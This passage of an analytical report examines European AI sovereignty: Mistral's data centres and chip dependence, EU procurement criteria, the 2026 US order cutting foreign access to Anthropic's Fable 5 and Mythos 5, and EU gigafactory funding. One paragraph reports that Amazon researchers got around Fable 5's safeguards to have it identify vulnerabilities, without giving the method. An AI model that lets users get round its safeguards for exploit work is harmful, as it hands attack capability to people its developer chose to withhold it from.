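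Lacroix replies that Mistral takes control where it can. He says it is too early for a company of Mistral's age to design a chip (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). He expects alternatives to appear and says Mistral would probably use a great chip for transformers, the design behind most language models, if someone made one. Mistral also talks to young European chip companies and tries to help them.

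Owning the chips and running the data centre doesn't end Mistral's dependence on American suppliers, but it means a dispute would affect its customers over years instead of on the same day. This is a reasonable position for a company of Mistral's size. The delay may be enough for a hospital that needs roughly the same number of summaries every year, but it would help much less with a plan to multiply capacity more than twentyfold by 2030.

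### Applying the Commission's criteria

The European Commission's framework for its own cloud purchases scores providers separately on several criteria, including legal position, data handling, operations and supply chain. Separate scores suit this comparison because no hosted option is best on all four.

Mistral has a legal advantage over Amazon and OpenAI because it is a French company with no American parent. Amazon owns the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and OpenAI Ireland belongs to an American group. Mistral's US business and suppliers are still a disadvantage, since the Commission looks for protection from foreign legal claims. A public hospital running open-weight models on its own machines would be least exposed to such claims.

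AWS makes more complete written promises than Mistral AI about data and operations. It commits to keeping customers' content and the settings they create in the EU, subject to its exception for government orders, and to using only EU-based staff. Mistral commits to a location for inference on its EU endpoint but not for the control plane, and makes no comparable promise about staff location in its regional documentation. Buyers who mainly want European staff and systems might therefore prefer AWS, but those most worried about US courts would prefer Mistral.

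No option does well on supply chain. Moving from AWS to Mistral would change the chips' operator, but mostly the same companies would design them. Hosting GLM-5.2 would also add dependence on a Chinese developer for later versions.

Mistral cites no score under the framework in its August announcement. An assessor would need to know which suppliers handle requests to the EU endpoint, where the control plane runs, and who owns each group of machines. Mistral could also get different scores for different products. The independent European deployment it promised for Large 4 should score higher than the EU endpoint.

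### The Digital Resilience Index

In his statement for Mistral AI's announcement, Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, says the Digital Resilience Index (IRN in French) will help businesses "measure their digital dependence". He doesn't explain how the index is calculated or give a score for Mistral.

By that description, the index measures the customer's position, while the Commission's framework grades the supplier. Two hospitals could both buy from Mistral but depend on it to very different degrees. One might use Mistral Large 3 through the EU endpoint and keep a tested copy of the weights with a second host, so it could switch within a day. The other might have built its records system around the proprietary OCR 4, with no replacement ready. A useful index would give the second hospital a worse result, even though both have the same French supplier.

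## Build European capacity or secure access to the best models

Mistral and the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz both want many more data centres in Europe, but they disagree about who should run them. Mistral wants European companies to own the machines so that nobody can cut off their access. Barczentewicz thinks Europe would lose too much without the strongest American models. He would invite American companies to run machines in Europe too, so that cutting Europe off would also hurt American users.

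### Mistral's case for ownership

Mistral AI's policy paper *European AI: A playbook to own it* makes 22 proposals. One is that governments should commit years ahead to buying computing capacity from European providers, the same idea as European Compute Units but with governments as the customers. Public buyers in strategic sectors would also have to prefer suppliers controlled by EU citizens or companies. They could buy elsewhere if no suitable European product existed, the need was urgent, or their existing systems required it.

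Private companies would get a 20% tax credit for using certified European AI infrastructure, or 30% for small firms and strategic sectors. Suppose a year of computing costs €1 million from an American cloud and €1.4 million from a European one, the largest gap that Capgemini's chief operating officer mentioned. The 20% credit would cut the European bill to €1.12 million, removing most of the price difference, and the 30% credit would cut it to €980,000, removing all of it. Taxpayers would pay €280,000 or €420,000 for that one customer. Mistral sells what these rules would favour, so a government has good reason to ask what it would get for the money. Mistral argues that decisions, data and profits would stay in Europe.

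Arthur Mensch has made a similar argument about electricity. He wants France to give French and other European AI companies priority for its cheap nuclear power, according to Chang's *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms* (2026). Mistral argues that if American companies buy the power, they can sell AI services that run on it at far higher prices.

Selling computing brings in far more revenue than selling the electricity it uses. A 1 megawatt (MW) site that runs all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost about €440,000 at an assumed €50 each. Mistral expects to earn about €17 million a year from each megawatt in Sweden. But perhaps 30% to 40% of five years' revenue would go to chip suppliers, mostly Nvidia. A quick grid connection also matters more to Mistral than cheap power. Halving the electricity price would save it about €220,000 per megawatt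 a year, while a year's delay would cost it about €17 million per megawatt in revenue.

Six days after Chang's report, Mistral announced that it would rent capacity to Microsoft, which can resell services that run on it. This arrangement is close to what Mensch warned about, except that Mistral earns rent on the machines.

Owning computing capacity doesn't give Europe the best models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their strongest ones. A gigawatt of European capacity would not have given any European agency access to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that prompted much of this debate.

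### Who in Europe could use Mythos

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026. The model finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human expert, so Anthropic gave a preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real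 time, so it switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

Most of the dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the two earlier posts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Europeans could use |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 partners got Mythos Preview | Britain's AI Security Institute could test it |
| 2 June | Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Some European organisations were due to get the preview |
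| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out | Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US order took effect | Neither new model |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 | Neither new model |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | Fable 5 |
| By 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 for ENISA |

Ordinary customers in both Europe and America therefore lost Anthropic's best general model for 19 days. Access to Mythos was much less equal. The June expansion included organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and several other European countries, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies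 Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview during the order. It is unclear whether any European testers did.

In early June, ENISA had an invitation but no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. So the order, which Constantin also reports cut ENISA off, delayed access the agency was about to get and didn't interrupt work in progress.

The order was in force for only 18 days of the five months between the unveiling and ENISA's first tests. The US government also caused some of the remaining delay, because Anthropic was still coordinating with it in July over partners abroad. The EU had to set up security safeguards, and it negotiated with Anthropic over how much access the company would have to EU systems, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. By contrast, ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release,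 according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, so the developer's own policy can matter as much as Washington's.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

### Barczentewicz's case for access

Barczentewicz wrote *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* (2026) while the US order was still in force and just after Z.ai had released GLM-5.2. He found the model impressive and placed it five or six months behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He calls it a dangerous misconception to conclude from this, as some Europeans did, that Europe could build its own AI and accept being a few months behind.

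His main example is cybersecurity. Defenders have to secure a whole system, while an attacker needs only one way in. Once weaker models catch up with Mythos, attackers will be able to find the flaws it found, so defenders have to fix them in the months before that happens. He thinks a short lead is just as valuable in military work, intelligence and financial markets.

He also wants Europe to depend less on American models. Many routine tasks don't need the best model, and he runs small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba in a legal research system he is developing. He still uses the strongest models to write the code and check the small models' work.

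For the tasks that do need the best models, he wants Europe to have something to bargain with. If American companies ran part of their own service from European data centres, a US order that cut Europe off could disrupt American customers as well.

| | Mistral | Barczentewicz |
|---|---|---|
| Who should own the machines | European-controlled companies | Europeans and Americans |
| Who should get electricity | European AI companies first | Anyone who can build, with faster connections |
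| What public bodies should buy | European products where suitable ones exist | The best available for defence and security |
| What governments should pay for | Purchase commitments and tax credits | Perhaps nothing, if permits and connections are fast |
| What protects Europe from a cutoff | Its own substitute | The damage to the United States |

The June order is evidence against this kind of deterrence, since the US government issued it even though Anthropic's American customers also lost access to the models. Officials may not have expected that, because the order covered only foreigners. The order lasted less than three weeks, so harm to American users might shorten a cutoff even if it doesn't prevent one.

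Barczentewicz's plan would also need enormous computing capacity. Mistral's whole target for 2030 is about the size of one site Amazon already runs for Anthropic. If American companies kept only that much computing in Europe, they could probably move the work to the United States after some disruption. The plan's data centres would give American companies, and therefore American courts, more control over computing in Europe.

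The two sides disagree most directly about the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. It would sort public bodies' cloud and AI services into four levels of security. Barczentewicz approves of limiting it to the public sector and matching the rules to the risk. But he objects that the ownership rules for the higher levels would keep American AI out of defence and intelligence, where he thinks Europe needs it most. Buyers could get an exception if they had no reasonable alternative, but they might first have to hold a tender and show that it failed.

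Mistral wants the same law to include a European preference, with an exception for cases where no suitable European product exists. That exception could answer much of the objection if buyers judged suitability separately for each task. A ministry could then buy an American model to look for software flaws and a European one to summarise letters. The dispute would mostly be about how to tell when the European model is good enough.

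### When a weaker model is good enough

A hospital that wants a model to summarize its doctors' letters needs to know how often the model makes a serious mistake, such as leaving out an allergy or changing a dose. It can learn little about this from the model's rank on a general index. Instead, it can define those mistakes in advance and have doctors look for them when they grade the model's summaries of old letters.

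If the doctors find no serious mistakes in 500 summaries, the true rate is probably below 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a hospital with 100,000 letters a year could still have up to 600 serious mistakes. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 summaries with no serious mistakes. The hospital should also run the same letters through a stronger model and compare both models' summaries with ones its own staff wrote. If the stronger model makes no fewer serious mistakes, the hospital has no reason to pay for it.

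The comparison should also include staff time. Barczentewicz warns that adapting a weaker model can take so much expert work that it costs more than it saves. This is less of a problem for a hospital that does the same task 100,000 times a year than for a lawyer with a new question every day. Using a model a few months behind the best is a small disadvantage for the hospital, and a cutoff like the one in June would matter little if the hospital had a tested open model ready.

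In cyber defence, whether a model is good enough depends on what attackers have. Suppose a company that makes hospital software has 200 serious flaws and can fix ten a week. If it started with Mythos in early April, it would finish in late August, but if it started on 10 September, it would not finish until late January 2027. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, so as early as December 2026, and some might release them without safeguards. A company that started in September could therefore be exposed for two months.

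But if the company could fix 20 flaws a week, it would finish in November despite the late start. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, not finding them. This weakens Barczentewicz's argument a little, because Europe can make up for some lost time by hiring more engineers, though they would still need to know what to fix.

Weaker models can find some of the same flaws. The US order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested other models and said that less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same vulnerabilities. One vulnerability came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, which every model tested could reproduce, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Those particular flaws were therefore easy to find, but the tests don't show how many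 of the 10,000 others a weaker model would have missed.

A better test would be to give Large 4 or GLM-5.3 software as it was before Mythos's discoveries and count how many of the same flaws the model finds. If Mythos found 100 and the weaker model found 90, a defender with the weaker model would leave ten open to an attacker with a stronger one. The testers would have to exclude flaws that were public before the weaker model's training ended, because the model might remember them.

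Repeating this test on new software requires access to both models. Europe therefore needs some access to American models to find out where it can do without them, even if it wants to depend on them less. ENISA can now start on this, and the Commission is working with its Joint Research Centre on a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026, Techzine reports.

The law may also help. The EU has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary, according to The Next Web. But a regulator's power to examine a model doesn't necessarily include the power to let companies use it, such as a hospital's software supplier.

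### What the EU has funded and what it has only discussed

On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids to build seven AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running models. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). At Mensch's estimate of about €43 million per megawatt, €30 billion would pay for about 100 MW at each site, or roughly 700 MW in total, which is less than Mistral alone hopes to have in 2030.

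The public money would come in stages. According to razomua.media's *European Union to Build Seven AI "Gigafactories"*, up to four projects could each get €100 million at first and €400 million later, and up to three larger ones could each get twice as much. If that is right, the first payments would total no more than €1 billion and all payments no more than €5 billion, so national governments may be expected to provide the other half of the €10 billion.

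EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, will join several countries in buying computing time from the winners of its AI gigafactories call, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). This is close to the purchase commitments Mistral asks for. France and Sweden, where Mistral has its sites, are among the 18 countries in the joint purchasing agreement, Agence Europe reports.

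No consortium has won a gigafactory contract yet. EuroHPC has extended the original November deadline and now lists both 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners get chips, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The gigafactories will therefore probably rely on American hardware, as Mistral's own data centres do.

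The EU's special envoy for industrial AI has gone much further and proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). That share gets harder to reach as other regions build. If the world had 100 gigawatts in 2030, Europe would need 15, which would cost about €645 billion to build from nothing at Mensch's estimate. Europe already has some of that capacity, but the gigafactory money would pay for only a small part of the rest.

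| Plan | Money | Stage in early December 2026 | Mistral's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, €20 billion private hoped for | Open to bids or under evaluation | No bid announced |
| 15% of world capacity by 2030 | Unclear | The envoy's proposal | None known |
| Purchase commitments and tax credits | Would come from governments | Mistral's proposals | Would benefit as a supplier |
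| Mistral's GPUs in France and Sweden | European Investment Bank loan of about €1 billion | Under consideration in July | Would receive the loan |

Mistral doesn't appear to have announced a bid for a gigafactory, though Capgemini, one of its anchor customers, belongs to a consortium bidding for one in France. A French gigafactory might buy Mistral's models, but it would compete with Mistral for chips, electricity and public customers.

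The EU isn't relying on Mistral for models either. In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*. The consortium will get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year.

### Is Mistral still a research company?

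If Europe needs better models more than it needs extra machines, Mistral may be spending its money on the wrong thing. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) argues that Mistral is now in a different business. A research lab hires scientists, collects data and buys computing time. Mistral now also has to find land and electricity, install thousands of GPUs, keep them running and replace them before they are too old. This gives it a bigger market, but also higher costs, more competitors and new dependencies.

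FW.MEDIA also points out that Mistral hasn't said whether September's €3 billion includes shares bought from existing holders. If it does, Mistral has less than €3 billion to divide between research and data centres.

Mistral replies that research and infrastructure support each other. In its policy paper, it argues that ordinary cloud infrastructure is poorly suited to training the most advanced models and slows innovation. Large 4 is good evidence for this, because Mistral trained it on about 3,800 GPUs in its own data centres. That is 12% of the roughly 31,800 chips Mistral has arranged for Bruyères-le-Châtel, so paying customers can help cover the cost of machines that researchers use for a few months at a time.

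The danger is that customers and Mistral's own researchers will need the same machines. A customer with a five-year contract can insist on the capacity it has bought, but the researchers have no contract. If a new site opens late, Mistral can most easily cover the shortage by postponing its next training run. Large 4 already trails the best Chinese open models, and a delay of several months would leave Mistral further behind. Mistral could answer the criticism better by publishing how much of its capacity it reserves for research.

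### Selling sovereign AI in Singapore

In November 2026 Mistral chose Singapore for its Asia-Pacific headquarters. It plans to double its staff in the region to 200 by 2027, according to *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’* (Ang, 2026). Mistral began working with Singapore's defence ministry in 2024, when the company had about 20 employees. In 2025 it agreed to work more closely with the home affairs ministry's technology agency on video, robotics and cybersecurity.

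Mistral is a foreign company to Singapore, though, and France or the EU could restrict what it exports, just as the United States restricted Anthropic. Mistral's Regional Endpoints don't help much, because they offer only European and US regions, so a Singaporean bank using them would be sending its data abroad.

Mistral can offer Singapore more control by providing open weights, which the defence ministry could run on its own servers. But as in Europe, a local cloud company would need Mistral's permission to sell access to Large 4, and the ministry would depend on Mistral for the next version.

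Singapore can already get much of this from China. Its national AI research programme built its latest model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the bank OCBC runs more than 30 internal tools on open models, including DeepSeek, Ang reports. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, says Chinese suppliers usually lack some of the software or the engineers that companies need to put a model into use. More than 70% of Mistral's team in Singapore are scientists and engineers who work directly with customers. It is reasonable for Mistral to sell this help, but doing so is a service business and moves the company further from pure research.

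Singapore would also have trouble following Mistral's advice to European governments, which is to favour locally owned suppliers. If Singapore's public bodies preferred suppliers under domestic control, they would choose Mistral only when no suitable Singaporean product existed. Mistral can still offer Singapore a model that it can run itself and an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers.
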